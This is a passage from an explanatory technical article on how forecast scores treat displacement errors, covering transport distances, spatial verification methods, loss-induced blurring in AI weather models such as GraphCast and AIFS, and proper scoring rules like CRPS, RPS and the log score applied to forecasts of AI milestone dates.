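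Unbalanced transport lets the grader create or destroy rain for a penalty, so the forecast and observed totals need not be equal. *Examining Entropic Unbalanced Optimal Transport and Sinkhorn Divergences for Spatial Forecast Verification* (Francis, Cotter and Mittermaier, 2024) sets a penalty of d²/2 for moving one unit of rain a distance d. The penalty for unmatched rain depends on a parameter ρ. In the simpler of the paper's two versions, ignoring a term that speeds up the calculation, it is ρ per unit. A displaced storm then receives a smaller penalty than an empty forecast if d²/2 is less than ρ, or equivalently if d is less than √(2ρ). The paper calls √(2ρ) the reach.

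They tested the score on two identical circles 80 grid points apart. With a long reach, the score grew with the square of the displacement, as it should. When they shortened the reach from 100 points to about 70, removing some of the rain carried a smaller penalty than moving it. On real forecasts, their scores agreed on average with expert ratings, but the comparison covered only nine cases and the experts saw little difference between the models.

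### What the test shapes revealed

The Spatial Verification Methods Intercomparison Project gave research teams the same artificial forecasts so they could compare methods. The observed rain was an ellipse. Two forecasts moved it sideways, by 50 and 200 grid points, without otherwise changing it. Three others moved it by 125 points and also distorted it. Ahijevych, Gilleland and colleagues report the results in *The Spatial Verification Method Intercomparison Project*, including these for the two pure shifts.

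| Measure | Moved 50 points | Moved 200 points |
|---|---|---|
| Threat score (point-matching) | 0 | 0 |
| MODE, distance | 50 | 200 |
| SAL, location error | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Partial Hausdorff distance | 41 | 191 |
| DAS | mostly displacement | amplitude only |

Of the five forecasts, an ellipse stretched to eight times the correct area had the highest threat score because it overlapped the real rain. The partial Hausdorff distances are slightly shorter than the actual displacement because they use the 75th percentile. Using the maximum gives the exact displacement. DAS behaves differently in the last column because the storm was beyond its search distance.

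The distorted shapes were harder to diagnose. In one, the ellipse was four times too wide and a quarter of the correct height. MODE wrongly identified this as a rotation, and SAL did not detect it. CRA attributed 63% of the error to pattern, but only the deformation methods clearly showed that the shape had been stretched in one direction and squeezed in the other. The partial Hausdorff distance for the three distorted forecasts ranged from 141 to 186 points, although each was displaced by 125 points, so a single distance can mix errors of shape with errors of place.

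The project also asked about two dozen experts to rate real rain forecasts from 1 to 5. One model's forecasts for 1 June and 4 June 2005 both showed no skill on a standard point-matching score for heavier rain, but the experts clearly preferred the one for 1 June. Most of the newer methods also ranked 1 June higher. DAS ranked 4 June higher with a rain threshold of 1.52 mm and 1 June higher with a threshold of 1 mm, so a seemingly technical choice decided the ranking. The expert ratings are also an uncertain standard, because the panel included software engineers as well as meteorologists, and nobody told them which kind of user to have in mind.

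### Distances on a calendar

The simplest equivalent of CRA for dates is to slide the whole forecast along the calendar and report the lag at which it fits best. Near has to move one quarter later and Far four quarters later. Unlike a symmetric window, the lag has a direction, so the grader can see that both were early. The None forecast fits equally badly at every lag. A single lag for a whole series can mislead if some events came early and others late, since the errors may cancel. A uniform shift also can't describe a forecaster who had everything happening too fast. A pace multiplier, which stretches time uniformly, fits that error better.

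Dynamic time warping allows the lag to vary. Samara, Laperre and colleagues (2021), in *The Dynamic Time Warping as a Means to Assess Solar Wind*, used it on forecasts of the speed of the solar wind, the stream of particles from the Sun. The method pairs points in the forecast series with points in the observed series under three rules. The first points must pair with each other and so must the last, the pairing can't go backwards in time, and no point may be left out. One point can pair with several. If s_i and q_j are values in the two series, the lowest cost of aligning them up to that point is

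D(i, j) = |s_i − q_j| + min{D(i−1, j−1), D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1)}.

The formula penalizes differences in value but not differences in time. Near therefore scores 0, as would a forecast of quarter 2, while None scores 1 because the milestone must pair with a zero. The grader reads the displacement from the pairing. Far scores 2 only because its milestone is in the first quarter, which must pair with the outcome's first quarter. An extra empty quarter at the start of the calendar would lower its score to 0. For the same reason, Samara and colleagues recommend starting and ending a test in quiet periods.

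Samara and colleagues also limited the pairing to two days either way, which was roughly the largest timing error of their model. Any error beyond such a limit gets the double penalty again. If the limit on the calendar is one quarter, a forecast of quarter 2 scores 2 and None still scores 1. Time warping does help with errors inside the limit. In two of the periods they examined, the model had a larger squared error than a flat line at the average speed because its fast streams arrived late. Time warping ranked the model above the flat line both times.

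Transport is easy to calculate for displacement in time. The grader keeps running totals for the forecast and the outcome, adds up the absolute gaps between them in each period, and divides by the overall total. Suppose a forecaster expects a benchmark score to rise by 10, 20 and 10 points in quarters 2, 3 and 4, but the same gains come in quarters 3, 4 and 5. The running totals differ by 10, 20 and 10 points in quarters 2, 3 and 4, and dividing the sum of 40 by the total gain of 40 gives a displacement of one quarter. The same calculation works on probabilities, but whether it rewards honest reports is a separate question.

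### When is a late forecast worse than none?

For events on a list of dates, the grader can pair each predicted event with at most one actual event. Each pair adds a penalty equal to the time between the two events, and each unpaired event adds a fixed penalty u, measured in quarters. The score is the lowest total penalty that any pairing achieves. If a forecast places an event d quarters from its actual date, pairing the two adds d, while leaving them unpaired adds 2u, for a false alarm and a miss. The forecast's penalty is therefore the smaller of d and 2u. A forecast of no event gets a penalty of u for the miss.

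| Price of an unmatched event (quarters) | Near | Far | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 1 | 4 | 6 |

A displaced forecast beats None exactly when d is less than u. If u is two quarters, Near is better than None and Far is worse. Far becomes better only when u exceeds four quarters, so a grader who thinks a warning that is off by a year is still better than silence has to set u above that.

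Neuroscientists use the same idea to compare the timing of nerve impulses. In the Victor–Purpura distance, as *Distinct neuronal types contribute to hybrid temporal encoding strategies* describes it, inserting or deleting an impulse adds 1 to the distance and moving one adds q per unit of time, so u is 1/q units of time. *SpikeShip* gives the distance as the difference in the number of impulses when q is 0, and as the total number in both records when q is very large. For the milestone, that total is 2 for Near, 2 for Far and 1 for None, the same as their squared errors. The double penalty therefore arises when q is so large that, even for a near miss, moving the event adds more to the distance than deleting it and inserting another.

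If late warnings are less useful than early ones, the grader can penalize them more. Suppose the penalty is 1 per quarter for early forecasts, 2 per quarter for late ones, and 4 for a miss. An early forecast then scores better than no forecast if it is less than four quarters off, and a late one only if it is less than two quarters off. The penalty for a false alarm doesn't affect either limit as long as it is positive. It only determines how much worse than no forecast a badly displaced one can score.

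Researchers who track aircraft and other moving objects have built two versions of this score that treat None differently. The OSPA metric, defined in *Optimal Subpattern Assignment Metric for Multiple Tracks (OSPAMT Metric)* (2018), caps the penalty for a matched pair at a cut-off c and gives every unmatched object a penalty of c. A displaced forecast of a single event therefore never scores worse than None, however far off it is. *Generalized optimal sub-pattern assignment metric* (2016) adds a parameter α that lowers the penalty for an unmatched object. With α = 2 and plain distances, that penalty is c/2, so a displaced forecast scores worse than None if it is off by more than c/2.

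Another advantage of setting α = 2 is that the total splits into location errors, misses and false alarms, as *Spooky effect in optimal OSPA estimation and how GOSPA solves it* (2019) shows. Suppose a forecaster expects major AI-run cyberattacks in quarters 2 and 6, and they happen in quarters 3, 6 and 8. With c = 4, the best pairing matches the two predictions to the attacks in quarters 3 and 6 and leaves the one in quarter 8 unmatched. The total is 3, with 1 for the one-quarter displacement and 2 for the miss. Such pairing makes sense only when the events are interchangeable. Different milestones on a list are not, so each prediction should be compared with its own outcome.

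Some graders penalize a missing or invented item more than any misplaced one. *LMM Modality Transfer* (2026) uses transport distance to compare a grid of labelled blocks produced by an AI model with the correct grid. The penalty for a missing or invented block is the full diagonal of the grid, √(H² + W²) for height H and width W. On a 10-by-10 grid that is about 14 cells, farther than any block could be misplaced, so a model never gains by leaving out a block it might misplace.

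Conflict researchers have used a transport measure to score errors in place and time together. *Lessons from an escalation prediction competition* (2022) describes a contest in which 15 teams forecast monthly changes in deaths from armed conflict in Africa, either by country or by grid cells about 55 km wide. Most cells see no change in most months, and Hegre (2023) notes that cell-by-cell scoring tends to favour "nihilistic" models, such as those that predict no change. For the grid forecasts, the organisers therefore included the pseudo-Earth Mover Divergence, which Greene and colleagues had introduced in 2019. It scores near misses in space and time better than distant ones, and it can penalise moves in one direction more than in the other. But mean squared error remained the contest's main measure, and many teams tuned their models to it.

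## What did point-by-point scoring do to AI weather models?

People usually use a score to judge a finished forecast, but in machine learning a score can also be the loss, the number that training reduces by repeatedly adjusting the model. The first AI models to rival conventional global forecasts typically used mean squared error as their loss, calculated grid point by grid point. Subich and colleagues date the breakthrough to 2023, when GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet matched or beat ECMWF's physics-based model up to ten days ahead. But their forecasts were too smooth. For example, GraphCast's forecast of Storm Eunice three and a half days ahead made the storm too weak and blurred its details.

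### Why small features fade first

Squared error is lowest when a forecast varies less than reality, with the best ratio of forecast variation to real variation equal to the correlation between the two. This rule applies separately at each scale because a weather map is mathematically a sum of waves, some thousands of kilometres long and others no bigger than a storm, and the map's squared error is the sum of the waves' squared errors. Training keeps the long waves close to full strength because models can place them accurately for days, but weakens the short ones because models soon can't predict where they will be.

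*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) gives a formula for one wave. If the wave has amplitude A and ℓ crests around the globe, and the forecast displaces it by an angle Δ, the mean squared error is

A²(1 − cos ℓΔ).

A forecast that leaves the wave out has an error of A²/2. Suppose another forecast includes the wave but displaces it by 50 km. If the wave has 200 crests, they are about 200 km apart, so the forecast is off by a quarter of a wavelength and its error is A², double that of leaving the wave out. If the wave has 5 crests, they are 8,000 km apart, and the same displacement gives an error of less than 0.001 A², far below A²/2. The two forecasts have equal errors when the displacement is one sixth of a wavelength.

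Subich and colleagues saw this while training a coarse version of GraphCast. They tracked the strength of its predicted temperature waves about 400 km long and how well those waves correlated with the real ones. After a brief adjustment, the two measures moved almost together. The model first damped the waves, then partly restored them as it learned to predict them. Later training on forecasts up to three days ahead increased the smoothing at longer lead times. *WP-MIP* (2026), a comparison of AI and physics-based models, describes a more extreme case. An AI model from the China Meteorological Administration (CMA) loses energy at all wavelengths below about 8,000 km, and its forecasts resemble the average of many forecasts, probably because its fine-tuning penalised errors up to ten days ahead.

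### The missing energy

An energy spectrum shows how much of a map's variation comes from each wavelength. A blurred forecast has too little energy at short wavelengths. GraphCast's grid points are about 28 km apart, but its five-day forecasts had lost a quarter of the real energy at a wavelength of 1,250 km. Subich and colleagues call that wavelength the model's effective resolution, though they admit that the 25% cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) show in *AIFS-CRPS* that ECMWF's first AI model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), also steadily lost fine detail as the forecast went further ahead, while the physics-based model kept it.

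The loss of detail matters most for extreme weather. Five days ahead, GraphCast predicted Hurricane Ian's position to within about 125 km, but made the storm unrealistically weak. Large-scale winds steer a hurricane, so a model with blurred forecasts can still predict its track. Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2025), in *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, found that the version before the first operational one predicted light rain too often and rain above 10 mm too rarely. They suggest that smoothing and the model's coarser grid may explain the shortage of heavy rain.

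Blurring also makes models harder to compare, because part of a smoother model's lead in squared error may come from the smoothing. GraphCast's developers therefore ran extra tests that allowed for optimal blurring, to show that smoothing alone did not explain their model's lead.

The blur does not necessarily keep growing. *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* (2026) found that most models still had over 70% of their initial small-scale energy at the end of very long forecasts, and GraphCast and AIFS even tended to gain some. Much of the smoothing in such runs must therefore be present from the first steps.

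### Separating strength from position

Subich and colleagues kept squared error but changed the part that rewards blurring. At each wavelength, the earlier split of squared error reduces to two terms, with s_f and s_x now the strengths of the forecast and real waves and r the correlation between them:

(s_f − s_x)² + 2·s_f·s_x·(1 − r).

The second term, for waves in the wrong position, shrinks when s_f shrinks, so a model can reduce it by weakening any wave that it can't place. The new loss replaces s_f·s_x with the larger of the two squares:

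(s_f − s_x)² + 2·max(s_f², s_x²)·(1 − r).

Under the new loss, weakening a forecast wave below its real strength increases the first term and leaves the second unchanged. If the real strength is 1 and the correlation is 0.5, reducing the forecast wave's strength from 1 to 0.5 lowers its squared error from 1 to 0.75 but raises the new loss from 1 to 1.25.

They started from the published GraphCast model and trained it further with the new loss, first on single six-hour steps and then on forecasts up to three days long. This took 26.2 GPU-days, compared with roughly a GPU-year to train a similar model from scratch. The effective resolution improved from 1,250 km to about 160 km, but the two figures don't quite measure the same thing, because the original model has too little energy at scales below its limit and the new one has too much in long forecasts. The original model made tropical cyclones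 too weak. The new model corrected this for cyclones from the summer of 2022, with about the same position errors as before.

The formula can also score the four forecasts in the eight-quarter example. Splitting the calendar into waves requires treating it as a loop, with quarter 1 following quarter 8. If a missing wave counts as zero correlation, the results are as follows.

| Loss | Near | Far | None | Spread |
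|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Modified loss | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.02 |

The None forecast now does worst and Spread loses its advantage, but Near and Far still tie. The modified loss is also unsuitable for scoring probabilities. A forecaster who believes Spread's four values of 25% should expect a loss of 1.83 from reporting them, but only 1.50 from putting 100% on any one of the four quarters. That is acceptable for a model that must produce one realistic weather map, but it would reward false certainty in people's forecasts of dates.

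### Training on several forecasts at once

The other main remedy is to train the model to produce a range of possible forecasts. ECMWF's AIFS-CRPS adds random noise inside the model, so each run gives a different forecast from the same starting point. Its loss is a version of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares a set of forecasts with the outcome. For two forecasts, the loss is their average distance from the outcome minus half the distance between them.

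Suppose a storm has an even chance of hitting a town. A single forecast of half a storm has a squared error of 0.25, while one that randomly predicts either a full storm or no storm, with equal chance, has an average squared error of 0.5. The loss for a pair of forecasts reverses this order. Two forecasts of half a storm have a loss of 0.5, because they are identical, leaving no distance between them to subtract. Two independent random forecasts have an average loss of 0.25.

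AIFS-CRPS kept realistic detail throughout its forecasts and beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble by 5 to 20% for most variables in the lower and middle atmosphere. ECMWF began running an operational version, AIFS ENS, on 1 July 2025 (ECMWF, 2025).

Google DeepMind first used a different method, a diffusion model called GenCast, which starts with random noise and removes it step by step until a complete weather map remains. The training loss for these steps is still a squared error, but every run starts from different noise and ends in one particular map, so the result isn't an average of many possible maps. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) then introduced FGN, a model trained on CRPS. FGN improved on GenCast's CRPS by 6.5% on average, produced a 15-day forecast eight times faster, and avoided the loss of fine-scale energy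 over the full 15 days. Google's *WeatherNext 2* uses this method, and its successor is also doing well. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's forecasts of hurricane tracks have been the most accurate so far in 2026, ahead of the official ones.

FGN's loss still scores each location separately. Alet and colleagues point out that a separate model for every location could minimise that loss without producing a coherent map. They think FGN's design avoids this because all the randomness in its 87 million output values comes from 32 random numbers that each affect the whole map. FGN's maps of some variables contain faint honeycomb patterns that match the model's internal mesh.

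### Better maps with the same scores

Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel (2025), in *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model*, show that a point-by-point score can fail to detect forecasts with the wrong wavelength. They used sine waves with random positions as both forecasts and outcomes, and varied the wavelength of the forecasts. The ordinary CRPS was the same at every wavelength. A second version of the loss, which scored the coarse, medium and fine parts of each wave separately, was lowest at the correct wavelength.

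They then trained AIFS-CRPS with a two-part version of this loss. The new version's standard skill scores were nearly identical to the original's, but its maps were more realistic. The original had too much fine detail, so scoring each point separately can produce either too much detail or too little. ECMWF adopted a multi-scale loss for AIFS ENS in May 2026. The same upgrade made the forecasts from its single-forecast model less smooth, but Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that the added realism did not translate directly into better verification scores.

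In a larger comparison, *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models*, Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield (2026) trained small models with twelve different losses. CRPS at single points controlled fine detail poorly, and so did a score that treated the whole map as one object. Every loss that separated the spatial scales did better. The weight given to each scale mattered at least as much as the method of separating them.

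Neighbourhood scores can also fail to show the difference. *Scale-aware and spatially-localised optimisation of kilometre-scale MLWP models* (2026) compares detailed regional models trained on squared error, on a loss like that of Subich and colleagues, and on a loss based on wavelets, which are short waves confined to one part of the map. The models' spectra differed much more than their point-by-point or neighbourhood scores. Training on squared error markedly reduced fine-scale energy in wind and rain. The loss like Subich's recovered some of that energy, and the wavelet loss came closer still to the reference.

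### Testing storm forecasts with a 33 km window

Neighbourhood scores are still useful for judging whether a storm is roughly in the right place. StormScope, the AI model in *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations*, predicts radar, satellite and lightning maps for the United States on a 3 km grid. Its developers at NVIDIA and the National Severe Storms Laboratory tested it with square windows 11 cells (about 33 km) wide. As in *MW-Nowcast*, a cell on the forecast or observed map counted as stormy if any cell in the window around it was stormy.

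Exact matching would have given a forecast zero for putting a single-cell storm three cells (about 10 km) away, the same score as for putting it ten cells away. The window turns the forecast and observed storms into squares of 121 cells each. When the storms are three cells apart, the squares share 88 cells, and dividing the hits by the total of hits, misses and false alarms gives 0.57. When they are ten cells apart, the score is 0.05. Exact matching is less severe for large areas of rain, which still partly overlap after a small shift. It would be least informative for the most violent storm cores, which are small and matter most for warnings.

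The test covered 929 forecasts from March to August 2025. The comparison model was the Warn-on-Forecast System (WoFS), a physics-based American model, corrected for its tendency to predict too many strong radar echoes. The results are for moderate to heavy rain.

| Minutes ahead | Real echoes caught, StormScope | Real echoes caught, WoFS | Forecast echoes that were real, StormScope | Forecast echoes that were real, WoFS |
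|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 75% | 47% | 75% | 55% |
| 60 | 64% | 40% | 65% | 48% |
| 120 | 50% | 34% | 53% | 45% |

StormScope's lead did not depend on the window. The model led by a similar margin in a separate test that matched whole storms one to one. For storms that formed after the forecast began, a match also required the predicted and actual starting times to be within 10 minutes of each other. A storm forecast in the right place but 20 minutes late therefore still incurred the double penalty.

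The window also hid a flaw in NowcastNet, another AI model. In the case studies, its storms broke up into fragments that looked little like real storms, yet it scored slightly better than StormScope on this test for all but the heaviest rain. A fragment anywhere in the window earns the same credit as a well-formed storm. StormScope was ahead at every intensity on the probabilistic Fractions Skill Score, which measures how much of the window the storm fills.

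### From thousands of cases to a handful

GraphCast learned to blur its maps because blurring reduced its loss, and it had a huge number of examples to learn from. The first stage of AIFS-CRPS's training alone adjusted the model 300,000 times, using weather data from 1979 to 2017. New cases are also plentiful. According to ECMWF's *aifs ens 2.0*, the ensemble produces 51 forecasts four times a day, each covering 15 days in six-hour steps. That is more than 12,000 global maps a day, though many of them describe the same weather.

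Only a handful of major AI milestones arrive each year, so a human forecaster gets too little feedback to gradually learn to blur predictions as the weather models did. A forecaster could still work out from the scoring formula that vague answers score well. This would be harder to detect than blurring in weather models, because researchers can compare a weather model's spectrum with decades of real maps. With five milestones, a grader can't tell whether someone who puts 25% on each of four quarters is hedging or giving an honest opinion. The weather case is a closer guide to what would happen if developers trained an AI forecaster on many thousands of resolved questions.

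## Which probability scores reward being close?

The ranked probability score (RPS) and its continuous form, the CRPS, reward forecasts for putting more of their probability close to the actual outcome, even if not exactly on it. The log score depends only on the probability a forecast gave to what happened. All three are proper, meaning they give forecasters no reason to hedge, so the choice between them depends on whether closeness should count.

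### "When?" and "by when?"

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. A probability of 100% scores 0, 25% scores −1.39, and 0% scores minus infinity. Statisticians call this score local because the probabilities of outcomes that didn't happen don't affect it. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, notes that the log score is the only one that is both local and proper.

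The RPS works with cumulative probabilities. Let F_k be the forecast probability that the event happens by the end of period k, and let O_k be 1 if it has happened by then and 0 if not. With K categories in order,

RPS = Σ (F_k − O_k)²,

where the sum runs from k = 1 to K − 1. Lower is better. In the eight-quarter example, the milestone arrives in quarter 5, and a ninth category, "later", gives None somewhere to put its 100%.

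| Forecast | Probability of quarter 5 | Log score (higher is better) | RPS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near (quarter 4) | 0 | −∞ | 1 |
| Far (quarter 1) | 0 | −∞ | 4 |
| None (later) | 0 | −∞ | 4 |
| Spread (25% on each of 3 to 6) | 25% | −1.39 | 0.375 |

Each term of the RPS is the squared error on a yes/no question about whether the milestone will arrive *by* the end of quarter k. Near is wrong only about quarter 4. Under the quarter-by-quarter score, where the question was whether the milestone would arrive *in* each quarter, Near was wrong about both quarter 4 and quarter 5. The RPS therefore removes the double penalty, and it grows by 1 for each further quarter of displacement.

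Far and None tie because the calendar ends at quarter 8, so the RPS counts "later" as quarter 9, four quarters after the outcome. On a sixteen-quarter calendar, None would score 12 and Far would still score 4. A grader who uses the RPS for dates should therefore choose the end of the calendar before the forecasts come in. Milestones that haven't happened by the end of the calendar need separate treatment.

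Squared error over separate categories is neither local nor sensitive to distance. Suppose an event happens in quarter 5, and two forecasters each gave that quarter 25%. The first put the remaining 75% on quarter 4, and the second put it on quarter 1. Both have a log score of −1.39 and a squared error of 1.125, but their RPS values are 0.56 and 2.25.

Published results often give only the probability assigned to the actual outcome, which is enough to calculate a local score but not the RPS. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, gave a 2.3% probability to the actual outcome of a question about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Domain experts gave it 8.6%. The log scores are −3.77 and −2.45. To calculate the superforecasters' RPS, a reader would also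 need to know how they distributed the other 97.7%. In yearly steps, the RPS would be 0.95 if they had put all of it one year too late, and 9.5 if they had put all of it ten years too late.

*A Market for Trading Forecasts* (Raja, Pinson and colleagues, 2022) formally defines sensitivity to distance by comparing the cumulative probabilities of two forecasts. One forecast is more distant from the outcome if its probability that the event has already happened is never lower than the other's before the outcome, and never higher from the outcome onwards. A score is sensitive to distance if the more distant forecast always scores worse.

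By this definition, Far is more distant than Near. But it doesn't rank Near against None, because Near was too early and None was too late, so a score could be sensitive to distance and still rank None above Near. The RPS ranks Near higher because it counts being a quarter early the same as being a quarter late.

### Why transport distance rewards false certainty

Transport distance also seems a natural way to score a forecast of a date. When the outcome is a single date, the sum of the gaps between the forecast and observed running totals equals the average distance between the forecast dates and the observed date, weighted by probability. Near gets 1, and so does Spread, which has a quarter of its probability at each of the distances 2, 1, 0 and 1.

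The tie suggests that something is wrong, since Spread gave the right quarter a 25% chance and Near gave it none. The larger problem is that the score rewards forecasters for overstating their confidence. A forecaster who believes Spread thinks the milestone is equally likely in quarters 3, 4, 5 and 6. For that forecaster, the expected distance from quarter 4 to the outcome is (1 + 0 + 1 + 2)/4 = 1. It is also 1 for quarter 5, and 1.5 for quarters 3 and 6. An honest report has an expected penalty of 1.25, the average of these four distances. Putting 100% on quarter 4 lowers the expected penalty to 1.

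Whatever a forecaster believes, plain transport distance gives the lowest expected penalty for putting all the probability on the median date. The expected penalty is an average of the expected distances from each date, weighted by the probabilities the forecaster reports, and the median is the date with the smallest expected distance. The score therefore rewards forecasters for hiding their uncertainty. For this reason, *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* classifies another group's transport-based score for forecast maps as improper.

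The CRPS corrects the incentive by subtracting half the forecast's own spread:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½·E|X − X′|.

Here y is the outcome, X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast, and E means the average. Two draws from Spread are on average 1.25 quarters apart, so its score is 1.0 − 0.625 = 0.375. Near has no spread, so its score stays at 1. Both values match the RPS because the two scores are equal on a calendar with equal steps. The RPS differs from transport because it squares the gaps between running totals before adding them. Spread's gaps of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 add up to 1, but their squares add up to 0.375.

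The forecaster who believes Spread now has an expected penalty of 0.625 from reporting it and 1.0 from putting everything on quarter 4. Machete (2012), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, proves the general result. If the true cumulative probabilities are P and the forecast's are F, then on a calendar

expected CRPS = Σ P_k(1 − P_k) + Σ (F_k − P_k)².

The forecaster can't change the first sum, and the second is zero only for an honest report.

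The factor of one half matters because, if a grader subtracted the whole spread, the forecaster's best report would move every cumulative probability halfway towards 50%. A forecaster who believes Spread would then put 25% on quarter 1 and 25% on "later", despite considering both impossible.

### Quantiles and the cost of a wrong date

Forecasters don't always give a full distribution. They may give quantiles instead, such as the dates by which they think the milestone has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of having arrived. The S-score, also called the quantile score or pinball loss, handles these. For a quantile level α, a stated quantile q and an outcome x,

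S = α·max(x − q, 0) + (1 − α)·max(q − x, 0).

The grader averages this penalty over the quantile levels. Suppose a forecaster gives quarters 3, 4 and 6 as the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles, and the milestone arrives in quarter 5. The three penalties are 0.25 × 2, 0.5 × 1 and 0.25 × 1, for an average of 0.42. Near has all three quantiles in quarter 4 and gets 0.5, while Far gets 2. If the grader averages over every possible level and doubles the result, the S-score becomes the CRPS.

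The formula also describes the loss from a decision. Suppose a planner prepares for date q, and loses α for each quarter of preparing too early and 1 − α for each quarter of preparing too late. The S-score is then the planner's loss, and the α quantile is the date with the lowest expected loss. If a grader penalises each quarter late twice as much as each quarter early, forecasters who must name one date do best to give the date by which they see a one-in-three chance of arrival. Their answers will look like forecasts that are too early unless the grader announces the penalties in advance and knows how to read the answers.

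*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) applies the S-score to data from a Forecasting Research Institute study in which 3,143 people gave 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles for 24 questions. The score has the same units as the question, so a question measured in thousands would outweigh one measured in single digits. The paper therefore ranks the forecasts within each question, from 1 for the most accurate to 0 for the least. The ranks still put near misses above distant ones but discard the size of the gap, so two forecasters with neighbouring ranks may be a week or ten years apart.

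The S-score also leaves much of the forecast unscored because it uses only three quantiles. A forecaster who sees a 10% chance of a very early breakthrough can't express that, and earns no reward for being right about it.

### How Metaculus scores a date

The forecasting site Metaculus uses the log score for everything, including dates. No exact moment has a probability above zero, so on date questions the score is based on the logarithm of the probability density, which is the height of the forecast curve at the date the event happened. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that the site adds a uniform layer of height 0.01 to every forecast curve to prevent extreme scores. It also limits how sharp a curve can be by capping its height at about 35.

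A local score on a smooth curve does reward closeness, though only through the forecaster's own stated uncertainty. For a bell curve with standard deviation s, centred d quarters from the outcome,

log score = −ln(s√(2π)) − d²/(2s²).

The log score's penalty grows with the square of the displacement, measured in standard deviations. The CRPS eventually grows in proportion to the displacement. This table compares them for bell curves centred one or four quarters early, without Metaculus's floor.

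| Centre of forecast | Standard deviation (quarters) | Log score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter early | 1 | −1.42 | 0.60 |
| 1 quarter early | 3 | −2.07 | 0.83 |
| 4 quarters early | 3 | −2.91 | 2.56 |
| 4 quarters early | 1 | −8.92 | 3.44 |

Both scores rank the four forecasts in the same order, but the gaps between them differ. The log score penalizes a confident forecast that is a year out far more heavily than the others. The CRPS mainly penalizes being a year out, and misplaced confidence increases that penalty by about a third.

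Because of the floor, the score no longer depends on distance once an error is large enough. Metaculus rescales the log so that a flat forecast gets 0 and the worst possible score on a continuous question is −230, which is 50 times the logarithm of 0.01. If the question's range were exactly the eight quarters, the narrow curve centred one quarter early would get about +33 and the one centred four quarters early about −225. Moving that curve further away could lower its score by only another 5 points. Near and Far, drawn as narrow spikes, would both get −230. A site with many forecasters needs a limit like this, since otherwise one mistake could outweigh hundreds of good forecasts.

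Machete finds that when two forecasts miss the true probabilities by equal and opposite amounts, the more uncertain one gets the better expected log score. Suppose an event has a true probability of 95%, and two forecasters say 99% and 91%. Their expected squared errors are equal, but their expected log scores are −0.24 and −0.21, so the cautious forecaster does better. The CRPS, like squared error, gives equal and opposite errors the same score. Machete recommends the log score where underestimating a rare event would do serious harm, and gives drought in Britain as an example.

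*Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts* reports the related criticism that density scores such as the log score don't encourage forecasters to put high probability near the outcome, and that models fitted by optimising the log score can have too much spread.

### The CRPS can still have a double penalty

The CRPS is sensitive to distance only along the scale of the quantity it scores. For a date question, that scale is time, so a forecast that is slightly early or late gets a small penalty. On a rain map, the quantity is the amount of rain. Calculating the CRPS at each point and averaging over the map measures how far the forecast amount was from the real amount at each point, so a storm forecast in the wrong place is penalized both where it was forecast and where it occurred.

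This happened in Skok and Pic's test with a shifted bump, where the point-by-point CRPS and the energy score both broke even at a shift of about 15 points, as mean squared error did. The energy score replaces the distance between two numbers in the CRPS formula with the distance between two whole maps.

| Forecast | Average CRPS | Energy score |
|---|---|---|
| Bump in the right place | 2.34 | 25.19 |
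| No bump | 4.48 | 59.78 |
| Bump shifted by 25 points | 5.96 | 82.44 |
| Bump shifted by 50 points | 6.78 | 91.86 |

The forecast with no bump scores better than both shifted ones. The energy score does no better than the CRPS because it still calculates the distance between maps from the differences at each point. A map with the bump one place to the left and a map with the bump far away can be almost equally distant from the truth if neither bump overlaps the true one. Skok and Pic say the causes of the break-even point need more study. Every test used the same bump size and the same amount of uncertainty around it, so their results can't show how the break-even point would change for a wider event or a less certain forecast.

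The same applies to AI forecasts. If forecasters predict how much a benchmark score will rise each quarter, and a jump comes one quarter late, the CRPS for each quarter's gain will count the error twice. If they instead predict the date when the score will pass 80%, the CRPS will count the error once, in proportion to the delay. Graders can often convert the first kind of forecast into the second if the forecasters gave whole possible paths for the score, not just a separate range for each quarter.

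### Proper scores with a built-in tolerance

Forecasts of maps can't always become forecasts of dates or positions, but there is a general way to make a score tolerate displacement and stay proper. The grader chooses a transformation T, applies it to both the forecast and the outcome, and scores the results with any proper score S:

S_T(F, y) = S(T(F), T(y)).

*Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts* proves that the new score is proper too. To transform a probability forecast, the grader transforms each possible outcome and keeps its probability. For example, if T adds up the rain over a river basin, a forecast of possible rain maps becomes a forecast of possible totals, and the forecast isn't penalized for putting a storm in the wrong part of the basin. T could also take the highest value in an area, or the fraction of the area above a threshold, which Roberts and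 Lean used for the Fractions Skill Score. A weighted sum of proper scores is also proper, so the grader can combine scores for several areas or sizes.

The simplest transformation of the eight-quarter calendar is to replace quarters with years. These fixed blocks have fewer boundaries, but a forecast that misses narrowly across one still gets no credit for being close. Near would score the same as Far, because quarter 4 is in the first year and quarter 5 is in the second.

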